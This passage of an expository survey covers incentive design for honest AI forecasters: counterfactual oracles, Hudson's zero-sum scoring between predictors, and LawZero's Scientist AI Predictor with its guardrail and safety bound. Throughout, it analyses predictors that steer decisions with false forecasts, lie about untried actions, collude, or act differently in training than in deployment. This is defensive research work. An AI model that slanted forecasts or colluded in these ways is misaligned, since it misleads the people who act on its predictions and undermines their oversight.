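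These questions avoid the main weakness of the design. A sound argument or a correct proof stays sound whoever reads it, unlike a forecast of ticket sales, which can become wrong when buyers read it. It therefore doesn't matter that the oracle predicts what researchers would write if its answer were hidden. The arrangement could also save a great deal of labour. If a research group sets 100 week-long tasks and hides 1 answer in 100, its members would on average do one task themselves and read predictions of the other 99. The saving depends on the oracle predicting a week of research well, which is much harder than predicting whether a concert will sell out.

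For the low-bandwidth oracle, two entries shared the prize. One, also by Dai, was to ask the oracle where on Earth to look for evidence of the most serious crime now in progress, and to reward it according to what a search found. The other was to give the oracle a plan for building a safe AI and a list of possible lines of criticism, and ask which one to pursue. People would explore the oracle's choice and one picked at random, and reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful. A similar entry was to ask for the location of the worst bug in a program.

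In the last two, the plan's flaw or the program's bug exists before the oracle answers, so a good answer reveals the problem rather than causing it. The crime question is less secure because it asks partly about crimes that people are still planning. Its reward rises with the seriousness of the crimes, so the oracle gains nothing from an answer that would lead someone to abandon a plan before the police find evidence.

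Some entries used a counterfactual oracle to direct actions. In Dai's entry, "Superintelligent Agents", the oracle predicts what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and a machine then does it. The committee could recommend further questions, compare the predicted results and choose among them. Each prediction might be honest, but the system as a whole would act in the world.

Armstrong's example was choosing among a million research projects. A low-bandwidth oracle could name one team to fund. The owners would fund that team and another picked at random, then reward the oracle after a year if they judged its team to have done better. This has the weakness described earlier, because being the oracle's choice may itself help a team succeed. A counterfactual oracle would instead name the team it expects to outperform others most consistently. After an erasure, the owners would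 fund two teams at random and compare them, so no team would benefit from the oracle's approval. But with a million projects, those two teams would almost never include the oracle's choice.

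## Predictors scored against each other when their forecasts guide a decision

A counterfactual oracle forecasts a world in which nobody reads its answer, but someone making a decision usually wants to know what would happen under each option. A conditional prediction is a forecast of what would happen if a stated action were taken. Hudson's reason for asking for conditional predictions is that a forecast affects the outcome only through how people respond to it, so once the question fixes the response, the forecast can't influence what it predicts.

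The ticket site can use this by treating its own announcement as the action. It privately asks for the chance of a sell-out if it announces 0.50, 0.70 or 1.00. With the reaction function f(p) = 0.7 + 0.3(p − 0.7), the correct answers are 0.64, 0.70 and 0.79. The site can then publish 0.70, the announcement that matches the chance it produces. Buyers see only the announcement, so the private answers don't affect sales. If those answers leaked, buyers would react to them as they do to announcements.

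But the site makes only one announcement per concert, so it can never check what the predictor said about the others.

### The forecast that nobody checks

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 how a predictor can exploit this. In their example, a client chooses between two actions and wants the one more likely to succeed. Action 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.25. The client asks one predictor about both, takes the action with the better forecast, and scores that forecast with the logarithmic rule. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened, so it is never above zero, and higher is better.

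An honest predictor gets action 1 chosen and expects a score of log 0.5, or −0.693. Suppose it instead says that action 1 has only a 0.2 chance of success and remains honest about action 2. The client takes action 2, and the predictor expects

0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 = −0.562.

The predictor scores better by lying because failure under action 2 is easier to predict than the outcome of action 1, which has even odds. The client can't discover the lie, since nobody tries action 1 and the forecast for action 2, the only one scored, is perfectly accurate.

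Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule for a single predictor avoids this problem if the client always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the client doesn't have to tell the scorer which outcomes it prefers. This is much of the appeal of using such a rule for an oracle, because stating everything one values is among the hardest parts of making AI safe.

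In Hudson's medical version, patients of a certain type have a 90 per cent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. An honest predictor gets the patients treated and has an expected Brier penalty of 0.16. If it falsely predicts that extra care would raise the risk above 90 per cent, the hospital withholds the care, which lowers the expected penalty to 0.09 but leads to 70 more deaths per hundred patients.

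At the ticket site, conditional questions bring back the original exaggeration. If the site publishes whichever announcement the predictor predicts would come true, the predictor can predict that 0.85 would come true and that no other announcement would. It then gains exactly as much as it did when it chose the published forecast itself.

### Subtracting the other predictor's score

Hudson's remedy is to ask two or more predictors about every action and score them against each other. Once the client has acted and the outcome is known, each predictor receives its proper score for the chosen action minus the average of the others' scores. These differences always add up to zero.

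The Brier score shows why steering the choice then gains nothing. If the chosen action succeeds with probability q, the expected penalty for a forecast p is again (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The uncertainty term, q(1 − q), is the same for every predictor, so subtraction removes it. With two predictors, the first one's expected score is

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

An action with an easily predicted outcome improves both predictors' penalties equally, and one with a hard-to-predict outcome worsens them equally. The difference between the penalties stays the same in both cases, so neither predictor has a reason to make the world more predictable or more chaotic. The same cancellation works for any proper scoring rule.

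This alone doesn't guarantee a good decision, because the predictors may disagree. Hudson's main theorem uses an "optimistic" decision rule, under which the client judges each action by the most favourable forecast any predictor gave it. Otherwise one predictor could forecast disaster for the best action, and the client would avoid that action and never test the forecast. The theorem also assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. It concerns equilibria, meaning sets of reports in which no predictor can do better by changing only its own report. The proof has three steps.

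1. A predictor that is honest about every action never expects a score below zero, because no rival can beat an honest forecast on average. The scores add up to zero, so in equilibrium every predictor expects exactly zero.
2. In equilibrium, no forecast makes an action look better than the best action really is. If one did, the client would take an overrated action. Some other predictor could then be honest about that action without changing the client's choice, since the exaggerated forecast would still be there, and would expect a positive score.
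3. Nor does any predictor make the best action look worse than it is. If one did, another could report the truth about it, get it chosen and expect a positive score.

So the client takes the best action and gets an honest forecast of its outcome. The expected scores for predictors A and B in Othman and Sandholm's example are as follows.

| Reports | Action taken | A's score | B's score | B's gain from switching to the truth |
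|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| A says 0.2 for action 1 | 1 | −0.223 | +0.223 | Already honest |
| Both say 0.2 for action 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.223 |
| A says 0.6 for action 2 | 2 | −0.253 | +0.253 | Already honest |
| Both say 0.6 for action 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.253 |

The lie that raised a single predictor's score now lowers A's score by 0.223. If both predictors tell the same lie, neither gains nor loses, but either would score higher by telling the truth.

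The rule doesn't reward honesty about actions the client doesn't take, but it limits how inaccurate the forecasts for them can be. In the example, B could get action 2 chosen by giving it a probability just above 0.5, which would score about −0.693 under the logarithmic rule. If A's forecast for action 2 has a lower expected score than that, B can gain by doing this. This rules out any forecast below about 0.08. The Brier score gives much weaker protection here, because a forecast of 0 is as close to the true probability of 0.25 as a forecast of 0.5 is.

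### Other ways to combine the forecasts

A client may not want to ignore the less favourable forecast whenever two predictors disagree. Hudson proves that averaging the two forecasts also works if the client's preferences meet a mild consistency condition, which any expected-utility maximiser satisfies. With three or more predictors, one honest predictor may be unable to outweigh the others. Hudson's preprint shows that averaging works again if groups of predictors can change their reports together, because all the others can then exploit a liar. The client can also pick one predictor at random and follow its advice.

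The client could also choose an action on which the predictors disagree whenever there is one. This rule gives them a strict incentive to be honest about every action, but it is too fragile to use. The smallest error makes the forecasts differ, and the client then picks an action without regard to how good it is.

According to Hudson's uniqueness theorem, a symmetric joint scoring rule can give these guarantees whatever the client prefers only if it has the zero-sum form, in which each predictor gets a proper score minus the average of the others' scores. The designer can still choose which proper score to use and add a term that depends only on the other predictors' reports. Hudson concludes that an incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

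That conclusion seems slightly too strong, because developers of the forecasting models described earlier already subtract a group's average reward to stabilize training. When the group is four answers to one question, each answer's adjusted reward is three quarters of Hudson's zero-sum score.

Zero-sum scoring also improves ordinary forecasts that don't specify an action. In *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, an account of the same project, Hudson considers publishing one predictor's forecast and showing it to a second predictor, which then makes a hidden forecast. At the ticket site, the second predictor would answer f(p), so the first would lose (p − f(p))², which is zero only for the honest 0.70. This loss has the same expected value as Boeken and colleagues' penalty, which needs two outcomes. Hudson's method needs only one outcome and a second well-informed predictor,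 so it could work for an election. It still gives the newspaper's forecaster no reason to prefer a 0.1 chance of a bank run to a 0.9 chance, and Hudson calls it a second-best solution.

### Describing actions finely enough

A conditional prediction removes the forecast's influence only if the action it is conditioned on is specific. Suppose a diner asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each of several restaurants. The forecast for one restaurant can still affect what they order there. If they learn that they are predicted not to enjoy the meal, they may order something cheap and, as predicted, not enjoy it. The diner could instead ask about every dish on every menu, but the list of actions would then be very long.

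Hudson shows that the client doesn't have to compare every action. The client splits the actions into two groups and asks the predictors what would happen if it repeated the procedure within each. It keeps the better group, splits that one, and continues until one action is left. Predictors can work backwards from the last comparison, so an honest forecast for a group describes the outcome of the best action in it. A million actions take about 20 comparisons.

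A shortcut needs only one comparison in equilibrium. The client first asks a predictor which action the client will choose, then compares that action with all the others taken together. The first question needs an ordinary score rather than a zero-sum one. Both methods rely on predictors that can work out the result of a long search before it happens.

### A toy environment where steering pays

Hudson tested the scoring rule in a small simulation with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network determined the true probability of each outcome under each action. A simulated user with random preferences chose among the actions, favouring those with higher expected utility.

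Unlike in ordinary training, Hudson's calculation included the forecast's effect on the user's choice, so that training would directly reward the model for steering that choice. One model trained this way without any protection, and two others trained on zero-sum scores. The first of the two competed against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts, and the second against a slightly different version of itself, made by randomly switching off parts of the network.

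| | No intervention | Zero-sum training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the actions the user chose | Highest | Rose, but stayed lower |
| Accuracy across all actions | Rose at first, then fell sharply | Kept rising |
| User's utility | Levelled off early, at a lower level | Kept rising |

Without protection, the model became better at forecasting what happened while its advice became worse. The two effects reinforced each other. The less accurate its forecast for an action, the more the model gained by keeping the user from choosing it, and training discouraged any correction that would have made the user more likely to choose that action. A developer who checked only the forecasts for chosen actions would have rated this model the best.

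In a second experiment, Hudson took a model that had already learned to steer and tried to train it to stop. Removing the reward for steering, which is like training only on historical data, reduced steering. Zero-sum training against an identical copy worked about equally well, as expected, since the two methods make nearly the same adjustments. Training against a slightly different version reduced steering faster and further, and gave the user more utility. Its advantage was statistically significant over removing the reward, but not over training against an identical copy. Hudson suspects that small disagreements helped because they gave the more accurate version an incentive to get a neglected action chosen.

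The results held when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, added more predictors or first trained the models on historical data. They show that the rule can withstand strong pressure to steer, but Hudson created that pressure on purpose. The simulated user also chose partly at random, so the experiment didn't test the harder case in the main theorem, where the client always takes the action that looks best. Hudson considers the theorems the main result because they concern predictors that pursue their scores more deliberately than current models do.

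### Randomising the choice, or paying for results

A client with only one predictor can still get honest conditional forecasts by sometimes taking an action that looks worse. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question from each exam. If the assistant picks the question at random, gives every question some chance of being picked, and divides the mark by that question's chance, each student's expected total is the same as if the assistant had marked them all.

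Suppose the client in Othman and Sandholm's example takes the better-looking action 99 times in 100 and the other once, and divides the score by the probability of the action it took, 0.99 or 0.01. An honest predictor's expected score is then −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255, whichever action the client favours. Lying about action 1 can't raise it, because the forecast for action 1 has full weight in the expected score however often the client takes that action.

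Chen and colleagues prove that forecasters in a market have a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if the client gives each action some chance of being chosen. The chance can be tiny, but the client must take the action if it is selected. In the hospital example, withholding extra care from 1 patient in 100 would lead to about seven more deaths per thousand patients. Hudson doubts that people could commit to taking a catastrophic action because it was randomly selected, and a predictor that shares this doubt has no reason to be honest about that action. Very rare actions also produce very little training data, and their scores are multiplied so heavily that they add a lot of noise.

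With zero-sum scoring, the client can randomise among only the actions it finds acceptable. Hudson proves that, under fairly mild conditions on how the client randomises, the predictors honestly forecast the results of each of these actions, and the client chooses each as often as it would if it knew the true probabilities. This would help developers who train an AI system on the predicted results of several actions but can carry out only one, because they need accurate forecasts for the actions they don't take.

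Chen and colleagues also consider asking one expert to recommend an action and paying the expert according to the result. A company choosing between solar and wind energy could offer an adviser a share of the profit, which would encourage the adviser to recommend the more profitable investment. In 2020, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied a similar scheme in which the expert's reward is proportional to the client's utility. The client can then always take the recommended action instead of randomising.

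The difficulty is measuring the result. Profit is easy to count, but a government would have to decide how good a policy's whole outcome was. Hudson argues in *Safe Predictive Agents* that if people could write down their values that precisely, much of the AI alignment problem would already be solved. If people instead report afterwards how satisfied they are, the expert gains by bribing or threatening them into a good report. An oracle rewarded for results also has a direct stake in how events turn out, which scoring for accuracy was supposed to avoid.

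Zero-sum scoring also has a drawback, because a client who compares conditional forecasts has to judge a range of possible outcomes for every action. That may be harder than paying for results, where the client judges one outcome that has already happened, and it gives predictors a chance to make a forecast look better than it is.

### When one predictor knows more

The most serious weakness of the zero-sum rule is its assumption that the predictors know the same things. An example from Chen and colleagues illustrates the problem, though they use it to show how a decision market can reward lying. Each expert's score in that market is the accuracy of their forecast minus the accuracy of the previous one, so it involves a subtraction, as the zero-sum score does. The previous forecast gives solar energy a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert knows that the chance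 for solar is 1/3 and agrees about wind.

If the expert is honest, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because they left the wind forecast unchanged. If the expert claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company invests in solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. This lie lowers the company's chance of profit from 2/5 to 1/3.

Hudson's optimistic rule would make the same bad choice even if the expert were honest, because the company would follow the most favourable forecast, which is the mistaken 2/3 for solar. When both predictors know the truth, they correct such errors because each can gain from the other's mistakes. When only one knows it, subtracting the rival's score still removes the uncertainty of the event but leaves the rival's error, so the better-informed predictor gains by steering the client to the action where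 that error is largest. If the rival knows nothing and gives every outcome the same probability under every action, its score is the same whatever the client does, and the better-informed predictor again has the full incentive to steer the client towards predictable actions.

Hudson searched at length for a rule that would handle private information and came to doubt that one exists. Part of the difficulty is that the client's choice reveals something about what the other predictors reported. A predictor therefore has reason to forecast what will happen if the client picks an action given those reports, which isn't the same as what it believes about the action beforehand. Hudson conjectures that predictors who repeatedly publish and revise their forecasts might converge on everything they jointly know, but hasn't ruled out that they would mislead each other in the early rounds.

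Two copies of one model have the same information, but their incentives depend on how each copy reasons about the other. A copy that considers only the effects of its own answer treats the other's answer as fixed and does best by being honest. A copy that expects the other to give the same answer as it does will expect the difference between their scores to be zero whatever it says, so the rule gives it no incentive to lie or to be honest.

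Two predictors could still collude if they share a goal besides high scores. They could give the same false forecast to achieve that goal and still score zero, as they would with honest forecasts. Predictors whose only goal is a high score can't both gain from colluding, because one's gain is the other's loss. Scoring predictors against each other therefore removes one reason to steer a decision, but a model with another reason would need another safeguard.

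Predictors that can do more than answer questions also have an incentive to cause outcomes their rivals don't expect. A commenter on Hudson's essay imagines an election that everyone expects Bob to win. A predictor could bribe Bob to withdraw and forecast a victory for Alice, which would make its own forecast right and its rivals' wrong. Hudson agreed that the predictor would benefit, but pointed out that a pure predictor can only make predictions.

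### Choosing which outcomes to forecast

A client can also misread honest forecasts, because an important action may have thousands of possible results. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) extends competitive scoring to cover which results a forecast should distinguish.

In their example, a manager chooses between keeping old software and deploying a new version. The manager values exceeding the target at 10, meeting it at 9, a minor failure at 5 and a major failure at 0. Given the full forecast, the old software has an expected value of 7.6 and the new version 7.45, so the manager keeps the old software. If the forecast instead combines some outcomes into one probability, the manager treats those outcomes as equally likely. Combining the two successes changes the expected values to 7.9 for the old software and about 7.4 for the new version, so the manager still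 keeps the old software. Combining the two failures as well changes them to 7.4 and 7.75, so the manager deploys the new version, even though every probability in the forecast is correct.

Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably get a single predictor to give the simplest adequate summary, because the predictor could leave out something important without the client noticing. They therefore add a second predictor. The first proposes a summary and scores higher the simpler the summary is. The second may divide the outcomes further, and if the extra detail changes the client's decision, it wins points from the first. In equilibrium, the first predictor gives the simplest summary that no further detail would overturn. The method can be combined with zero-sum forecasting, and one model can play both roles.

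They tested the method for choosing summaries on two tasks. In the first, a model revealed parts of a handwritten digit to a second model, the judge, which had to identify the digit. After training, the first model revealed about 35 pixels on average, and the judge was right more than 98 per cent of the time. In the second task, Claude Opus 5 proposed tests to help the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 decide which of two programs was better without seeing their code. A plain request produced nearly 14 tests. Strongly worded requests for brevity reduced this to just under two, but the judge then made worse decisions. Prompts that told the model to act as if it were being scored by the new method led to better decisions with fewer tests than the ordinary prompts did.

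The researchers also trained eight open models on the programming task with these scores. After training, six used fewer tests, and only one of the eight became significantly less accurate. Mid-sized models improved the most. The smallest failed to learn the method, and the largest gained little.

In both tasks, the correct answer existed before the model chose what to reveal, so the model had no future event to influence. The experiments support using competition to decide what a client needs to see. The evidence that competition stops predictors from steering a client towards predictable actions still comes from the theorems and the toy environment.

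## The Scientist AI Predictor, trained without feedback from its own effects

Scoring predictors against each other removes the reward for steering a decision, but each predictor's score still depends on what happens after a forecast. Bengio and colleagues remove this dependence by training their Predictor on a fixed collection of data, so the consequences of its published answers don't affect its score. Unlike a counterfactual oracle, which is scored only on hidden answers, the Predictor doesn't need a steady supply of live questions to learn from.

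The Predictor is the core of Scientist AI, a system that LawZero is developing. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, in Montreal in June 2025. In February 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio and twelve co-authors, had presented Scientist AI as a safer alternative to the general-purpose agents that leading companies were building. The 2026 paper develops the idea into detailed requirements and a mathematical safety argument. For some parts, including data preparation, it specifies what the part must do but doesn't give a complete algorithm.

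Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traces the misbehaviour of current agents to two stages of their training. The agents first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals. Reinforcement learning then makes them better at achieving goals, including some that nobody stated. LawZero wants to avoid both influences. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can affect the world). They aim to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

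### From claims to probabilities

A program first rewrites every source as a statement that is definitely true or false. Direct measurements, the output of programs and proven theorems count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that somebody said something, with its source and date. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but it can be true that Yoshua Bengio said it. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that calls its product safe. The record shows only that the company said this, and the Predictor has to infer from all the evidence whether the product is safe.

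Suppose, for example, that 80 per cent of such products are safe, and that companies describe 95 per cent of the safe ones and 90 per cent of the unsafe ones as safe. The company's statement then raises the probability that its product is safe only from 0.80, the prior, to about 0.81. If the product also passes a test at a laboratory that passes 90 per cent of safe products and 20 per cent of unsafe ones, the probability rises to 0.95. This is the posterior, the probability that follows from the prior and the evidence.

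Training aims at the posterior for every question the Predictor can receive. If P₀ is a prior over possible accounts of how the world works and Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records, the target is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

the probability of y given the context x and the data. The training loss must be zero only when the Predictor gives exactly these probabilities. Bengio and colleagues call this target honest because the prior and the data fix every answer, which leaves no room for a preference about what the answer causes. An honest answer can still be wrong if the prior is poor or the data are misleading.

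A model could fit many of these records by learning who tends to say what, without learning whether the claims are true. The design therefore includes an Explainer, a second trained component that proposes statements to account for the data. Whenever a source claims x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among its proposals. Bengio and colleagues expect factual explanations to be favored, because a single fact about a chemical compound can account for many separate reports of it. They suggest testing this assumption by inspecting the Explainer's proposals and checking that the Predictor's answers about whether a claim is true are consistent with its answers about who has asserted it.

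The Explainer also helps the Predictor answer questions. For the ticket site, it might propose that a concert clashes with a cup final. If the Predictor gives the clash a probability of 0.2, and a sell-out a probability of 0.3 with the clash and 0.8 without it, the overall probability of a sell-out is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70. The system can return these intermediate statements with the number so that people can check the reasoning.

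### What training may and may not use

Consequence-invariant training never rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or desired. This requirement applies to the training loss, the rule for updating the model and the rule for choosing among saved versions.

| Practice | Permitted? |
|---|---|
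| Rewarding an answer for what happened after people read it | No |
| Keeping the saved version with the smallest error in live use | No |
| Penalising a Predictor in training because its answers would lead to harm | No |
| Keeping the saved version that best fits the fixed dataset | Yes |
| Training the Predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers | Yes |
| Adding later observations to a larger dataset and training a new Predictor on it | Yes |
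| Withholding a finished Predictor's answer because it might cause harm | Yes, in a separate layer |

The design bans penalising harm in the Predictor's training because a Predictor that scored better when events turned out well would have an incentive to influence them, and it could improve its score by slanting its answers. The design leaves preventing harm to a separate program whose rules people can read.

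Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically, using a symmetry that swaps some possible futures for others that were equally likely beforehand and leaves the past unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it is exactly as likely to turn one Predictor into another as it is to turn the swapped version of the first into the swapped version of the second. A training process that favoured one future over an equally likely alternative would fail this condition.

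In their example, a counter moves one step left or right each turn, and the chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a predictor could steer the counter towards +5 without losing accuracy, by forecasting 0.75 whenever the counter is below 5 and 0.25 whenever it is above. It would forecast 0.75 at both +3 and −3. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because swapping left and right turns +3 into −3, so if it forecasts 0.75 at +3 it must forecast 0.25 at −3. It could still push the counter towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

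This protection works only between futures that were equally likely beforehand, and a bank run and a calm week seldom are. The definition also applies to the training process, not to each Predictor it produces, so an imperfect Predictor may still favour one future by accident. Bengio and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to verify from a model's behaviour, and they have not worked out exactly how it relates to the plain-language rule.

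### The Predictor's own answer as an intervention

The 2025 paper suggested asking an AI to assume that its output would have no effect. In the newer design, the published answer is a variable, and a question can set its value. When buyers are excitable, for example, the ticket site can ask for the chance of a sell-out if it publishes nothing (0.50) or if it publishes a forecast of 0.50 (0.62). Each question has one correct answer given the prior and the data, so the training target is unique even when several forecasts would come true if published.

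The Predictor has to answer as if somebody had set the published forecast to 0.90 regardless of the evidence, which causal models write as do(answer = 0.90). This differs from seeing a published forecast of 0.90, from which a reader may infer that the forecaster had evidence of strong demand. Setting the number can change the Predictor's estimate of future sales, but not its estimate of anything in the past, such as how popular the band already was. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an outside critique, says it is hard to see how an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design doesn't require an AI to do that, because the Predictor models its own answers.

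A single predictor scored on whichever action the client takes can score better by giving false answers about the alternatives, but the Predictor can't, because the result of the choice never affects its training. Its answers about untried announcements could still be wrong, because nobody observes what those announcements would have caused. Bengio and colleagues assume that future events obey the same causal laws as past ones, so that records of earlier announcements apply to new ones. They also suggest running small experiments in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset.

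A program called the scaffold then decides which number to publish. It looks for an answer q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate. This is the condition for a self-consistent prediction. With excitable buyers, the only solution is 0.70, but the newspaper's bank-run forecast has solutions at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, and it may prefer the one with the lowest predicted harm, which here is 0.1. If no solution exists, it can publish the number that comes closest to satisfying the condition.

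Here the newspaper favours calm because somebody wrote that preference into a program, whereas a score-maximising forecaster would have favoured a run because of how readers happen to react. This is still steering, but readers can find out about it and object. Heitzig would instead remove the choice by having the oracle report a range fixed by rule.

### Releasing or withholding an answer

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio describes the approach as getting safety by building honesty into AI. A true answer can still be dangerous, so the scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. Designers specify a harmful event H, and the Predictor estimates the probability of H if the system releases an answer and if it withholds the answer. The guardrail converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by a threshold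 α or more.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a bank run is 0.2 if the newspaper prints nothing, and that α is 0.5.

| Self-consistent forecast | Chance of a run if printed | Change in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.81 | Release |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | +1.79 | Withhold |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | +3.58 | Withhold |

A log-odds threshold can block even small absolute increases in the risk of rare events. With α at 0.5, the guardrail would block an answer that raised a risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.65 in 1,000, or from 50 to 62 per cent.

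The rule assumes that silence is the cautious option. If designers defined H as a deadly crush at a railway station, the guardrail might withhold a flood warning because it could cause a crush, even if the warning would save far more people than the crush would kill. Bengio and colleagues say that settings where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

Small risks can also add up. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds by just under 0.1 and the increases accumulate, a risk of 1 in 1,000 grows to about 95 per cent, even though each answer would pass a threshold of 0.1. A real system would also need a limit on the total, such as a risk budget that each released answer partly uses up.

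### The safety bound

The guardrail is only as good as the Predictor's estimates of harm. The paper calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, compared with permanent silence, by more than a limit that the designers choose. The main theorem says that at any point in training

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by their training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training increases a group's share of dangerous Predictors. An invented example with three groups shows how R and C combine.

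| Training loss | Dangerous share before training | Factor from training | Dangerous share after training | Share of trained Predictors in this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in 10 million | 5 | 1 in 2 million | 10% |
| Medium | 1 in 1 million | 20 | 1 in 50,000 | 30% |
| Low | 1 in 100 million | 100 | 1 in 1 million | 60% |

R is 1 in a million and C is 100, so the bound is 1 in 10,000. The actual chance in this example is about 1 in 150,000. The bound is higher because it combines the worst share from one group with the worst factor from another. If training could multiply the share by a million, the bound would reach 1 and guarantee nothing.

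The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the result's significance depends on the sizes of C and R. Nobody has measured either, but Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small.

Their argument about R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 healthy users. If harming each user takes 100 wrongly approved replies, the Predictor has to make 10,000 errors in the same direction to harm them all. If 1 Predictor in 100 made each error, independently of the other errors, only 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all of them. They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

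The illustration's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent, because one mistaken belief can produce thousands of errors. If 1 Predictor in a million had learned that flattery never harms anyone, it might approve all 10,000 replies, and R would be at least 1 in a million. Bengio and colleagues recognise that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare and to conflict with other things the Predictor has learned. Neural networks generalise from shared concepts, so errors with a common cause seem a more realistic threat than 10,000 separate errors.

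The argument that C is small depends on consequence-invariant training. If nothing in training depends on the harm that answers cause, training can favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, for example because the features that make a Predictor accurate also tend to make it dangerous. Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing models with equal loss and testing whether information available to the training algorithm, such as the size of the gradients, predicts which ones are dangerous. If the link is strong, C might be large.

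R is harder to estimate. It describes Predictors before training, and almost no random networks predict well, so researchers can't generate random networks and examine the good ones. They could instead search for dangerous Predictors among trained models with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

The theorem also measures harm by the posterior, not by what would really happen. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is toxic, a Predictor that helps distribute it doesn't count as dangerous. The paper includes a simpler result that needs no assumption about C. As training brings the Predictor closer to the posterior, the system becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. But developers would still have to show that the posterior itself is safe enough, and the result doesn't establish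 how long training must continue.

### Goals and knowledge hidden in the network

A network might develop goal-directed computation that nobody trained it to have. To predict people, it has to work out how they plan, and it might start using that ability for other purposes. Bengio and colleagues reply that a Predictor that exactly matched the posterior could represent a schemer without being one, because the prior and the data would determine all its answers. They would not fully determine an imperfect Predictor's answers, but to cause serious harm it would have to understate risks consistently across many questions, so the argument again depends on such patterns being rare.

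The training loss alone might not reveal the problem, because it is an average over many questions and the design requires only that questions about safety carry a noticeable share of the weight. If safety questions make up 1 per cent of training questions and the Predictor gets 1 in 1,000 of them wrong, the error appears in only 1 training question in 100,000. A Predictor can therefore have a low loss and still be dangerous, which is why the theorem compares Predictors with similar losses.

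A model that could tell training from deployment might also behave well only in training. LawZero lists a relevant experiment on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers altered a model's internal activity while it read one sentence in a text. They either switched off parts of that activity, as some training methods do, or added random noise. The models could identify the sentence during which this happened, often without a mistake, and could learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of alteration. The researchers discuss whether a model could use such clues to recognise that it is in training, but the experiment doesn't show that any model does.

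A related problem is that a network might internally represent a danger that its answers never mention. Researchers call extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge". In Scientist AI, the Explainer must write its reasoning as sentences, the Predictor gives each sentence a probability, and those probabilities determine the final answer. A convincing but false explanation should then conflict with other probabilities and increase the loss. This helps only with knowledge that the network can express in words, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved the problem.

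### Retraining as a slow feedback loop

Each Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, but the next dataset may include events that the Predictor's answers influenced. The hospital models described earlier made their own forecasts come true in this way. The design should reduce this danger by adding new records to the old ones instead of replacing them, and by having the Predictor answer a separate question about each action.

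The cancer centre's retrained model learned only from recent, untreated patients, so it predicted 20 per cent survival for fast-growing tumours. A Predictor trained on the older records as well could still estimate that 40 per cent would survive with radiotherapy. The records must show who received treatment, and the two groups of patients must be comparable or the data must show how they differ. If forecasts influence events and nobody records that influence, the Predictor may treat their effects as what would have happened anyway.

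The current Predictor also gains nothing by shaping its successor's data, because its own training uses only the fixed dataset. But developers could reintroduce feedback by releasing a series of Predictors, dropping the designs that do badly in live use and building on those that do well. Even if every training run followed the rules, live results would then determine which designs were kept, as they did when the ticket site kept its best-scoring versions. This would undermine Bengio and colleagues' requirement that the prior and the dataset serve only the search for truth. To avoid this, developers would have to judge new designs on data that earlier Predictors could not have influenced.

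### Agents built around a Predictor

Some users will act on every output. Suppose a factory has a program that generates 10,000 plans a day, uses the Predictor to estimate how much each would increase production, and carries out the one with the highest estimate. The combined system is an agent because it pursues a goal in the world. Bengio and colleagues accept this and claim only that the Predictor itself isn't an agent. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that success would lead to the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI.

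The Predictor still differs from an agent that gives advice. If the factory decided to carry out the lowest-rated plan instead of the highest-rated one, an adviser with its own goal would have a reason to change its ratings. An honest Predictor would give the same estimates whatever the factory intended to do with them.

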